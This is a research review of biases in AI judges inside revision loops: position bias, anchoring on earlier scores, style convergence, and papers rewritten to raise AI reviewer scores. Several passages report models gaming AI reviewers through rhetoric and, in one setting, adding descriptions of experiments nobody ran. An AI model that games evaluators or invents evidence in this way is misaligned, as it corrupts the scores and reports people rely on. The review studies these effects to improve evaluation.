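Some loops show the judge the old and new versions together and keep the one it prefers. In *Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026), an agent rewrites the instructions for a system that makes short explanatory videos by writing code. To decide whether to keep a rewrite, a judge compared videos on the same topic made under the old and new instructions, without knowing which was which, and voted three times per topic. The new instructions won 11 of 12 votes on four topics used for development and 8 of 12 on four held-out topics. But when the judge scored each video separately, the average scores for the old and new instructions barely differed.

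The order of the videos alternated between votes but always started the same way, so the new video came second in two votes out of three. Lin repeated all the comparisons three times. The judge chose the new video 48 out of 48 times when it came second, and 14 out of 24 times when it came first.

A judge's preference for the second position can produce the same votes as real improvement. Suppose two videos are equally good, the judge always picks the second one shown, and the new video is shown second in two of the three votes on each topic. The new video then wins every topic two to one, for 8 of 12 votes over four topics. The original result on the held-out topics was the same, with every topic split two to one.

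If a judge always preferred the second of two drafts, and a revision loop always showed it the old draft first and the new one second, the judge would approve every revision, whether or not the text had improved.

Lin reports that the judge picked the second video 81% of the time. This overstates the position bias, because the new video, which the judge may have preferred regardless of position, came second twice as often as the old one. Weighting the two orders equally lowers the figure to 71%. Two other judge models picked the second video in 67% and 62% of votes, with the same unequal split between orders.

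Lin also concludes that there is no statistical support for calling the new instructions better, since 14 out of 24 is close to half. But a video in the losing position has to be better than its rival to win half the time. On five of the eight topics the judge favoured the new video in both positions, on three it picked whichever came second, and on none did it favour the old video in both. If the two sets of videos were equally good, a five-to-nil split would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The judge probably preferred the new videos somewhat, although eight topics are too few to be sure.

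That preference may not have tracked quality. Lin read all 16 scripts and found that the new ones dropped 13 facts and added 6. The new video about the seasons, for example, no longer mentioned that the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. The judge received still frames and a digest of the storyboard, so it had no good way to detect these omissions. Here the judge's position bias and its lack of information both favoured the new version.

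The usual precaution is to show each pair in both orders equally often, but this is not quite enough when one position nearly always wins. Each version then collects many votes because of its position, and these obscure the few votes that reflect a difference between the versions. Lin's system now counts only the votes a version wins from first position, and declares a tie if the two versions win equally often from that position. Under this rule, a second rewrite won all four development topics and split the held-out topics two to two. The rewrite passed this test, but Lin chose not to adopt it.

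A label can also tell a judge which version is newer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels. This changed how often GPT-4o chose a given answer by 30 percentage points on everyday questions and 16 on creative writing. For Gemini, the changes were 16 and 4 points. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found a preference for the answer labelled as newer. It reports that judges rarely mention the date in their written reasons, so reading those reasons would not expose the problem. These results may not apply to labels such as "second draft", because a date of 1950 suggests that an answer is obsolete and a draft number does not.

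*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that is closer to a revision loop. It adds a note to an unchanged answer, stating that someone has carefully revised and refined it. Across the paper's seven tests, each using a different kind of cue, unfavourable wording lowered scores more than favourable wording raised them. A note announcing a revision is therefore unlikely by itself to explain a rise of several points.

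### When the judge sees earlier scores and answers

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the tendency to score a text differently because it is a revision "refinement-aware bias". They have a judge score an original answer, the refined answer alone, and the refined answer together with the original. The third score minus the second is I − F for a single round, the part of inflation that comes from history. In their illustration the three scores are 6, 7 and 8, so one point of the two-point rise would come from the history. Later studies have tested parts of the history separately.

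#### Earlier scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how showing a judge an earlier score affects its scoring. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt and gave an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while one Llama model's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. A loop that shows the judge its past scores could therefore keep rejecting work that has become good enough.

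Whether the judge sees an earlier score seems to matter more than how high that score is, at least sometimes. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an earlier score. The average was almost the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The prompt with the score also contained the attempt number, which may account for some of the drop.

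Telling the judge to ignore earlier scores did not reliably reduce their effect. The score GPT-4.1 gave a summary fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt and by 0.46 with this instruction. It fell by 0.63 when the prompt asked GPT-4.1 to reason through each criterion separately.

Seeing an earlier verdict can also make a judge less likely to correct a mistake. In a test on real marketing messages, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of another model's classification errors when it judged the messages without seeing the wrong labels, but only 11.3% when the prompt included them.

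Kapetanovic and colleagues used only low earlier scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether a high one would pull later scores up. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) suggests that it might. When models reviewing research papers had underrated one, a suggested score could lead them to raise their own and write a more favourable review. Overrating was harder to correct, because the reviews often kept their positive tone. If revision loops behave the same way, a score that has risen too high may tend to stay high.

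#### Other answers to the same question

A judge that sees earlier drafts may compare the new draft with them, as it might with any alternative answers. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested six judges on answers that a model had revised after reading the views of six invented people. Each judge scored the same revised answer with and without those views in the prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, showing the views raised Mistral 7B's scores when all six were correct and lowered them when all six were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen2.5-7B's scores barely changed.

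A contrast effect, in which an answer looks better beside bad alternatives and worse beside good ones, would produce the reverse pattern. In a revision loop, it would make a mediocre revision look good next to a weak first draft. But Guerra and colleagues' statistical model doesn't account for whether the scored answer agreed with the six views, so their results don't establish contrast as the cause. They do show that two judges can respond to the same context in opposite ways, so a developer can't safely assume that history always raises scores.

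The same study illustrates how much room judges' uncertainty leaves for context to change their scores. When the prompt didn't include the correct answer, four open models gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. When it did, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

#### Earlier work and comments

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a judge finds more errors when it hasn't seen how a text was produced. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and single reviews in the session that produced the work scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session, with the first review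 visible, scored 21.7%.

Song originally reported a clear advantage for fresh reviews over single reviews in the same session. That advantage disappeared after Song averaged over all runs and excluded one with unreliable records. Second reviews still did worse than fresh ones, but the two also differed in the language they used.

In another experiment, reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a second round of review raised the number of false complaints by 62%. Neither result concerns scores, but both matter in a revision loop. If seeing its own earlier comments makes a judge invent faults, the author model will have more chances to damage good text, as happened with the false complaints about instructions.

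A judge that sees the conversation history can also favour text written with that history in view. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from models that could see their own earlier replies with replies from models that saw only the user's messages. A GPT-5 judge that read the whole conversation rated the second kind modestly lower for quality. When the judge also saw only the user's messages, it often rated the two kinds about equally. The judge with the full conversation may just have marked down replies that didn't fit what came before. Still, the result resembles the essay experiment's finding that inflation was clearest when the author model and the judge saw equal amounts of history.

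### Which mechanisms could raise the score

Anchoring on past scores has the best experimental support, but low early scores would hold later ones down, so it can't explain the rise in GPT-3.5's essay scores by itself. It could still enlarge a rise that has another cause. Let Fₜ be a fresh judge's score after round t, and suppose the in-loop judge gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to its previous score:

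Sₜ = (1 − w)Fₜ + wSₜ₋₁, with S₀ = F₀.

Now suppose the judge also gives credit for following its advice, adding c points each time a revision does what it asked, whether or not the text gets better. If the fresh score stays level, the inflation after t rounds is

c(1 − wᵗ)/(1 − w).

With c = 0.5 and w = 0.5, inflation is 0.5 points after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.97 after five, and approaches 1. In this example, anchoring doubles the final inflation by carrying each credit forward. Inflation rises and then flattens, as GPT-3.5's in-loop scores did. The scale's upper limit could also have flattened those scores, so the similar shape only weakly supports the model.

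No published experiment appears to have tested whether judges give this credit. A third possibility is that a revision scores higher by contrast with a weaker earlier draft, but the evidence for this comes from other people's answers, not from showing a judge successive drafts.

A simple experiment could separate the effects of compliance, anchoring and contrast. Researchers would take finished essays from a revision loop and have the same judge score each one several times, changing only the history in the prompt. One version of the history would contain the comments the author model followed, and another would contain comments on a different essay. If judges reward compliance, the first version should get higher scores. Removing the past scores would measure anchoring, and replacing the earlier drafts with better or worse ones would measure contrast. Because the essay would stay the same,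 differences in quality could not affect the comparison.

Until then, hiding a judge's past scores and comments from it is a sensible precaution, but hiding the original essay may not be. Without the essay, the judge can't detect invented facts, such as the best friend GPT-4 made up for one student. The judge should therefore see the essay and be told to reject any fact about the student that the essay doesn't support.

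## How repeated rewriting changes style

The history given to a judge can change its score for a fixed text, but in a revision loop the text changes too. Some of that change would happen without a judge, because a language model tends to rewrite any text in much the same style. The judge's comments may then move the text further, towards features the judge scores highly. If judges also give higher scores to the author model's default style, scores can rise through rewriting alone.

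### Paraphrases that repeat in a cycle

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models that repeatedly paraphrase a sentence soon start to alternate between two versions, even though most sentences have an enormous number of possible paraphrases. Eight models each paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, working from their own latest version each time. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in the seventh round, "acts as a protection" in the eighth, and "serves as a safeguard" again in the ninth.

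The measure of repetition uses the edit distance d between two texts, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different):

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σᵢ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Tᵢ is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds, and the sum runs from the third round to the last. If every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier, τ is 1. τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that returned its text unchanged would also score 1, so a high τ alone doesn't show that a model is alternating between versions. But when Wang and colleagues compared every pair of rounds, they found that even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, and that neighbouring versions differed more.

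With each round, the paraphrases also became easier to predict from the previous version. This was true even when four models took turns paraphrasing and predictability was measured with Llama3-8B, so the favoured wordings were not specific to one model.

The cycle was hard to break:

- **Varying the prompt or the model.** Picking one of four prompts at random each round, or alternating between models, left the cycle in place.
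- **Adding randomness.** Versions differed more but still alternated, until the text turned into nonsense.
- **Asking for variety.** A prompt that demanded varied grammar and syntax lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67.
- **Editing 5% of the text between rounds.** Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.
- **Showing the previous version too.** When each paraphrase had to differ from the last two, the models settled into a cycle of three.

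Changing how the paraphrase was chosen had more effect. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the main experiment kept the most probable one. Keeping the least predictable one instead weakened the cycle but preserved less of the meaning. The selection rule therefore caused part of the repetition.

Models also cycled when asked to polish a paragraph (τ = 0.86), which is close to what an author model does with vague feedback. Wang and colleagues link the cycles to reversible tasks, where the same instruction can lead back to the earlier text. Unlike a request for a new anecdote, a judge's request for only livelier wording may meet this condition. GPT-4's rewordings in its Yoruba translation about the mice were substitutions of this kind.

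### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured how a text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length changed over 50 rewrites. Six models, all now old, started from 20 texts by people and had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination.

To find where the chains were heading, they fitted a line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one:

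final = I + s × initial

If s is between 0 and 1, rewriting brings texts closer together. Applying the line repeatedly leads to the value I/(1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor, with strength 1 − s. For example, if I is 80 words and s is 0.2, the attractor is 100 words. One rewrite would then take a 300-word text to 140 words and a 50-word text to 90.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. The definition is easy to meet, because errors in measuring the initial text also push s below 1. The differences in the attractors' strength are more informative. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so more freedom led to more convergence. Revision loops may therefore drift further than paraphrase chains, since a request to improve an essay gives a model more freedom than a request to rephrase it.

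The direction of change varied by model. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. The results of the first rewrite also didn't reliably predict the results of repeated rewriting. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one rewrite but more toxic after nine.

The same thing happens with code. In Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky's *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a model altered small programs 300 times in a row, and the experiment kept every valid change, good or bad. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional method that replaces random parts of the program did not converge like this, so the cause lies in how the model rewrites.

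Repeated rewriting can raise some human ratings even without a judge. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read either original content or content that had passed through 100 rounds of transmission between models. They found the transmitted version more polished and credible, though it conveyed less accurate information and a narrower range of perspectives.

### What one rewrite does to a personal story

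For newer models, van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gives the most detailed account of what changes. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal narratives, which averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style before and after. With a request to improve the story while preserving its meaning, all 13 moved in the same direction for all three models. These are some of the average changes:

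| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Function words (such as "the" and "of") | −8.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% |
| Contractions | −31.4% |
| Average word length | +8.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +52.7% |
| Emotion words | +14.4% |
| Commas | +66.6% |
| Dashes | +325.7% |

The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72% with repeated rewriting. In one story about a breakup, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds less distressed.

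The changes were about as large when the prompt only said "rewrite" (an average of 1.16 standard deviations) as when it said "improve" (1.11). Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average to 0.76, 32% lower than with "improve". This instruction worked better on what models add than on most of what they remove. It roughly halved the changes in emotion words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. It could also have the opposite effect, as when Claude added "Something inside me shifted" to a plain account of messaging a stranger.

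Although the vocabulary became more varied, the rewrites were more predictable than the originals to GPT-2, an older model that van Nuenen used as a neutral reference. A model may avoid repeating a word and still choose the usual word for each context. The increase in predictability matters for self-preference because many judges favour predictable text. Van Nuenen's results suggest that even one rewrite makes a human text more predictable, even when no judge is involved.

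Van Nuenen tested only one rewrite. In the paraphrase experiment, models mostly swapped synonyms in the rounds after the first, so the first rewrite of a human text may produce much of the total shift in style.

### Surface features that judges reward

A change in style inflates scores only when judges like the new style more than its quality deserves. Length is the best-known example. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested judges by adding the same harmless padding to answers. Its measure of bias was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that length still biased the verdicts of all five 2026 language models it tested, while bias from answer order had almost disappeared.

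Longer answers don't always score higher, though. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between an answer's length and its score was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of models trained for the task, but the extra length did not raise their scores. Padding may help less when a technical answer is clearly right or wrong.

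The bias towards formatting may be larger. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in markdown, which adds headings and bullet points, with answers in a casual style. Four of the five judges preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while people preferred it 57% of the time. But the human figure comes from two people and 30 pairs, so it could easily be off by ten points or more. The answers also differed in both layout and tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formatting.

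There is less evidence on tone by itself. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that emotional tone and appeals to authority affected current judges, but the effect of emotional tone depended heavily on the example. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. This makes it hard to express the effect of a confident tone as a single number.

### A single rewrite of 60 papers

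Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured how much a single rewrite can raise a judge's score. They took 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrite each one using one of four prompts. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the results. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer.

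The reviewers saw only the finished paper, so the history of the revision could not have raised their scores. The rewriter couldn't run new experiments. It was told to keep the length within 5% of the original, so extra length is unlikely to explain the gain. Baumann and colleagues regard the gain as gaming. They found that the edits were mostly stylistic and that the more substantive additions were largely interpretations the experiments didn't support. However, the reviewers were also told to consider clarity, which a rewrite can improve. No human reviewers scored the new versions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.45-point gain was inflation.

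The papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues converted each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then compared the lists. Average similarity rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. They report 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers can form only 1,770, so the comparison probably includes several versions of the same paper. The significance test therefore overstates how certain the rise is, though the rise may well be real.

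The rise in similarity could come from the rewriter's default style or from the reviews it was given. Every prompt included an AI review of the paper and its score, along with an instruction to aim for 10. AI reviews are repetitive. One stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Papers revised to follow similar advice will also become more similar. A revision-only control would have helped to separate the two causes and would have been cheap, at about $0.25 per rewrite.

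### Separating default style from the judge's influence

A judge's feedback can change style. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague feedback often stopped helping or lowered quality after a few turns, while specific requests reliably changed the feature they targeted. It is harder to tell how much of the change in a revision loop comes from such requests.

The effect of a judge's feedback on a feature such as average word length can be estimated by revising text for the same number of rounds with and without feedback. The change without feedback measures how far revision alone moves the text towards the model's default style, and subtracting it from the change with feedback gives what the feedback adds. But feedback also makes models rewrite more, as it did in Kim's experiment with tables, and the extra rewriting could itself move the text further towards the default style.

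A third loop would show whether feedback changes style through the judge's preferences or only by increasing the amount of rewriting. Its judge would be instructed to reward the opposite style, such as short, plain words, and would give about as much feedback as the ordinary judge. Suppose word length rises by 8% with rewriting alone and by 12% with the ordinary judge. A rise of 12% with the opposite judge would mean that feedback only increased the amount of rewriting, while a rise of 3% would mean that the judge's preferences influence the style. A fresh judge with the ordinary instructions could then score all the texts to show how much each change in style affects the score.

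Length would be a useful feature to test first, because some models shorten texts by default. If one of these models writes longer drafts with each round of feedback from the judge, the feedback is the likely cause.

Loops that choose between drafts need another comparison, because choosing is a separate way for the judge to influence style. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) offers a good design, although its models were retrained on the texts instead of revising them. It compares keeping every text, keeping a random 70% and keeping the best-scored 70%. The random condition is useful because discarding texts can reduce variety even when quality plays no part in the choice. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) also includes a condition without selection, to check whether rewriting alone explains the changes.

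No published study appears to have made the full comparison with a model judge's feedback, but three come close.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared revisions made with and without real or imitated user feedback. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash revise them. It fixed 95.6% of the errors when a comment explained the fix and 86.3% without a comment. Yet the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of comparisons and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, with ties in the rest. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it 54.6% of the time.

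In cases where only the revisions made with feedback fixed the error, those made without it contained a larger share of stylistic edits, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge was biased towards such edits. However, the errors in these cases were unusually hard to notice, since Gemini 3 Flash had missed them, so the judge may have missed them too. With the weaker Qwen3-8B as the author model, the judge preferred the revisions made with feedback, by 51.2% to 34.3%. Still, the Gemini result shows that a judge can prefer an unguided rewrite to a revision that fixes more errors.

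*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, which students wrote in 2021 and an expert commented on. When the students revised their own essays, the changes in meaning were small and went in different directions. Three models given the same comments made larger changes, all in much the same direction. Without the comments, the models increased emotional language even more, so the expert's specific feedback seems to have restrained their default style somewhat without removing it.

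In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo plan and write short stories, then review and revise them twice. In other versions of the process, people took over one of these roles. Human reviewers increased the variety of the stories much less than human planners or revisers did.

When the model wrote the first drafts as well as revising them, its stories were very similar to one another from the start, and two rounds of revision made them slightly less similar. Human ratings of their creativity hardly changed. The pull towards a default style may therefore matter most when a person writes the first draft, as in the college essay experiment, because a model's own draft is already in that style.

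The paraphrase test by Xu and colleagues suggests that a judge can reward the default style, but the fresh judge's marks in the college essay experiment suggest that this doesn't always happen.

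## What happens when papers are revised against AI reviewers

The largest tests of revision against model judges now use research papers. Thousands of submissions are public, many with scores from human reviewers, and some conferences have begun trying AI reviews. An AI reviewer is a model judge that reads a whole paper and returns scores and written comments. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 go further than the single rewrite Baumann and colleagues tested, using more papers, repeated revision, or both.

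### Ten rounds of edits to 984 papers

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing system for conferences on language technology. The conferences had rejected about a third of them. One open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and then edited it in response, repeating this for ten rounds. The same model checked each edit, and if the edit was not of a permitted kind, the paper stayed unchanged for that round. The loop kept every permitted edit whether the score rose or fell, so the results could not be inflated by selecting lucky scores. The reviewer saw only the current version, so the revision history could not raise its scores either.

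The editing model worked under three sets of instructions. The first allowed only cosmetic edits, such as clarifying or reorganising the text. The default set offered the same types of edit but neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. The adversarial set told the model to get the paper accepted by any means and allowed it to invent evidence. As a baseline, Qwen also reviewed the unedited papers ten times. The table shows how the overall score, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with the first review. The effect size is the average change, measured in standard deviations.

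| | Lower | Same | Higher | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new reviews | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Default edits | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Fabrication allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |

After cosmetic edits, 36% of papers scored higher, but 27% scored higher when they were reviewed again without any changes. The edits therefore account for only about 9 of the 36 percentage points. When Qwen reviewed each paper three times with the prompt used in the loop, it gave 79% of papers at least two different scores.

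The effect of cosmetic edits was still statistically significant, and it was larger for rejected papers, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell. But the experiment had no control group of papers revised without reviews, so the gain could have come from the reviews or from ten rounds of editing.

#### Permission to fabricate

Hatzel and colleagues expected invented results to raise scores a great deal, but these raised scores less than cosmetic edits did. The model nearly always chose to add descriptions of new experiments or comparisons, which the instructions allowed even if nobody had carried them out. It rarely chose to improve the reported numbers or make up other evidence. They suggest that the additions made papers inconsistent, which may have lowered their scores in later reviews, or that the model's safety training limited what it invented, but they tested neither explanation. The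 percentages for this setting match a total of 660 papers, not 984, so the results may not be directly comparable with those from the other settings.

This setting still contains some of the clearest inflation in the study. Among rejected papers, 40% of scores rose and 23% fell, a significant difference. Reporting an experiment that nobody ran can't make a paper better, so any rise it caused was inflation, regardless of what a human reader might have thought of the revision. Cosmetic edits are harder to interpret because some may have made the papers easier to follow.

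### Which changes in rhetoric moved scores

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, examined particular kinds of rewriting using 120 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference, 20 from each of six ranges of human scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 4,080 rewrites. Five models reviewed the originals and rewrites, 4,200 manuscripts in total, under an ordinary prompt and a strict one.

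In the main experiment, the rewriters changed one aspect of the rhetoric at a time, in opposite directions. They might make a paper's claims of novelty more assertive in one version and more cautious in another. Their instructions were to preserve the methods, reported values and findings. A program checked structural items such as citations, equations and code, but it could not check whether the meaning had stayed the same. These are the average changes in the overall score, on a scale that goes up to 10:

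| Aspect of the rhetoric | Change with more of it | Change with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The results count against the idea that scores inflate because judges reward any text a model has rewritten. A model wrote all the altered versions, yet the average change over the twelve kinds of rewrite was only +0.003 points with the ordinary prompt and +0.02 with the strict one. Half of the rewrites toned something down, which could have cancelled out a small bonus for model-written text. But changes to vocabulary and syntax hardly affected scores, so a model's choice of words was not enough by itself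 to raise them.

The strict prompt told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. It lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make them less sensitive to rewriting. Averaged over all twelve kinds of rewrite, Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its scores by about 0.2 points with either the ordinary or the strict prompt, while GPT-5 mini raised its scores by 0.08 with the ordinary prompt and 0.16 with the strict one. Despite this difference, the reviewers mostly agreed in preferring the more assertive version of a paper to the more cautious one.

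### Second passes, with and without a review

Li, Wang and colleagues also had the rewriters strengthen all six aspects at once. Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.29 points with the ordinary prompt and 0.46 with the strict one, while GPT-5.5's gained only 0.02 and 0.05.

When Opus rewrote its own versions under the same instructions, total gains rose to 0.41 and 0.62 points. A third pass added little. GPT-5.5's versions gained only 0.08 and 0.15 points over three passes. A loop that keeps only improvements may raise scores more. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 1.21 points out of 10 from such a loop before scores levelled off. This gain was well above the variation between repeated reviews.

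In another version of the procedure, the rewriter reviewed its own first rewrite and used that review to guide the second. For both rewriters and both prompts, these guided second rewrites scored slightly lower than unguided ones, by 0.01 to 0.07 points. The unguided rewrites come close to a revision-only control, which most revision experiments lack, and the comparison suggests that the content of the reviews did not raise scores.

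The comparison isn't perfect. The unguided prompt already asked for all six kinds of emphasis, so it was far from neutral. The guided prompt told the model to moderate anything described as overstated in the review, which may have removed some material that would have raised the scores. The two procedures also started from separately written first drafts. Only scores were compared, so the reviews may have improved the papers in ways the scores didn't reflect.

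GPT-5.5 was the only model that both rewrote and scored papers. It scored the papers it had revised on its own advice slightly below the originals, by 0.07 points with the ordinary prompt and 0.03 with the strict one. It scored the papers Opus had revised on Opus's own advice above the originals, by 0.38 and 0.48 points respectively. If self-preference or a shared misreading of the criteria had driven the gains, GPT-5.5 should have given its own revisions the largest gains. It did not, though this is evidence from only one model.

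### Low scores rise and high scores fall

Because of regression to the mean, a paper with an unusually low score will tend to score higher the next time, even if nobody has changed it. Some low scores are low because the reviewer happened to be harsh, and the next review is unlikely to be as harsh. Unusually high scores tend to fall for the same reason.

Suppose that a reviewer's scores average μ and that two reviews of the same unchanged paper correlate at ρ. If both sets of scores have the same spread and a straight line describes their relation, a paper that first scored x should change by

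(1 − ρ)(μ − x)

on average. With μ = 6 and ρ = 0.6, a paper that scored 3 should gain 1.2 points and a paper that scored 9 should lose 1.2.

The rhetoric study shows this pattern. The table gives the average change after one pass that strengthened all six aspects. It groups the papers first by the AI reviewer's original score and then by the human score.

| Original score | Grouped by AI score | Grouped by human score |
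|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.88 | +0.20 |

Grouping papers by their human scores avoids most of the regression to the mean, because those scores don't contain the AI reviewer's random errors. If rewriting helped weak papers much more than strong ones, this grouping should show a clear trend too. It shows very little trend, although the top group contains fewer than five papers. Human and AI scores agree only moderately, which would weaken a real trend but probably not hide most of it.

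For papers with the lowest or highest initial scores, it often made little difference whether the rewrite toned the paper down or strengthened it. Papers that GPT-5 mini had scored 4 or 5 gained 0.49 points on average after GPT-5.5 toned them down. Papers it had scored 8 or more lost 0.76 points after GPT-5.5 strengthened them. Li, Wang and colleagues accept that regression to the mean and the limits of the scale may explain part of the pattern.

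Regression to the mean affects the average gain much less when researchers revise every paper, because papers with lucky and unlucky first scores roughly balance. That was true of both the rhetoric study and *Review Arcade*, where new reviews of unedited papers raised and lowered about equal numbers of scores. Regression becomes a serious problem when researchers revise only the papers that scored badly.

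#### Revising only the rejected papers

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated the cycle of rejection and resubmission. They began with 100 papers written by humans and 100 written by models, which used predicted results in place of real experiments. DeepSeek-R1 played three reviewers and the area chair who oversees them. Each paper's score was the average of seven marks, and papers scoring at least 6 were accepted. DeepSeek-V3 used the reviews to revise rejected papers, up to five times each.

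| | All papers, first review | Papers later revised, first review | The same papers after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 5.94 | 5.66 | 6.02 |
| Written by models | 6.21 | 5.79 | 6.09 |

The 35 human papers gained 0.36 points and the 22 model-written papers gained 0.30. Both gains were statistically significant, but that doesn't show whether they came from the revisions or from regression to the mean.

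The first column gives a rough limit on how much of each gain regression to the mean could explain, because regression should raise a rejected group's average no higher than the average for all papers of its kind. For the human papers the limit is 0.27 points, so at least 0.08 points of the gain come from something else, though with 35 papers this remainder could easily be chance. For the model-written papers the limit is 0.42 points, which is more than the whole gain. Regression would explain all of that gain if repeated scores for the same paper correlated at about 0.3. An average of seven marks may well be more consistent than that, in which case revision did raise the scores somewhat. Reviewing the rejected papers again without revising them would have measured the regression directly.

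Scores from other models provide a partial check, because those scores were not used to select the papers for revision. For papers whose average DeepSeek-R1 score rose from 5.79 to 6.09, the average score rose by 0.10 points with GPT-4o, by 0.19 with Qwen3 and not at all with Gemini 2.5. These gains average about a third of DeepSeek's. Regression to the mean would produce such a gap, but the revisions also followed DeepSeek's comments, so they may have suited its preferences better than the other models'.

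Later rounds also give a paper more chances to pass by luck, because it leaves the simulation as soon as it reaches 6. Suppose a paper deserves 5.8 and its scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. It has about a 25% chance of reaching 6 in any one review, and a 77% chance of doing so at least once in five. All the model-written papers had passed after two revisions, but 5% of the human papers had not passed after five. DeepSeek's average score for those human papers rose only from 5.49 to 5.61. This doesn't show that repeated revision is ineffective, since any paper that improved enough would have left the group.

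Li, Gu and colleagues also had a model polish human papers without changing their content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, the average for all the human papers. Regression to the mean could therefore explain a rise of this size. But regression should appear in full at the first new review, and scores increased with the share of text polished, so polishing probably had some effect of its own.

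### Whether people thought the papers had improved

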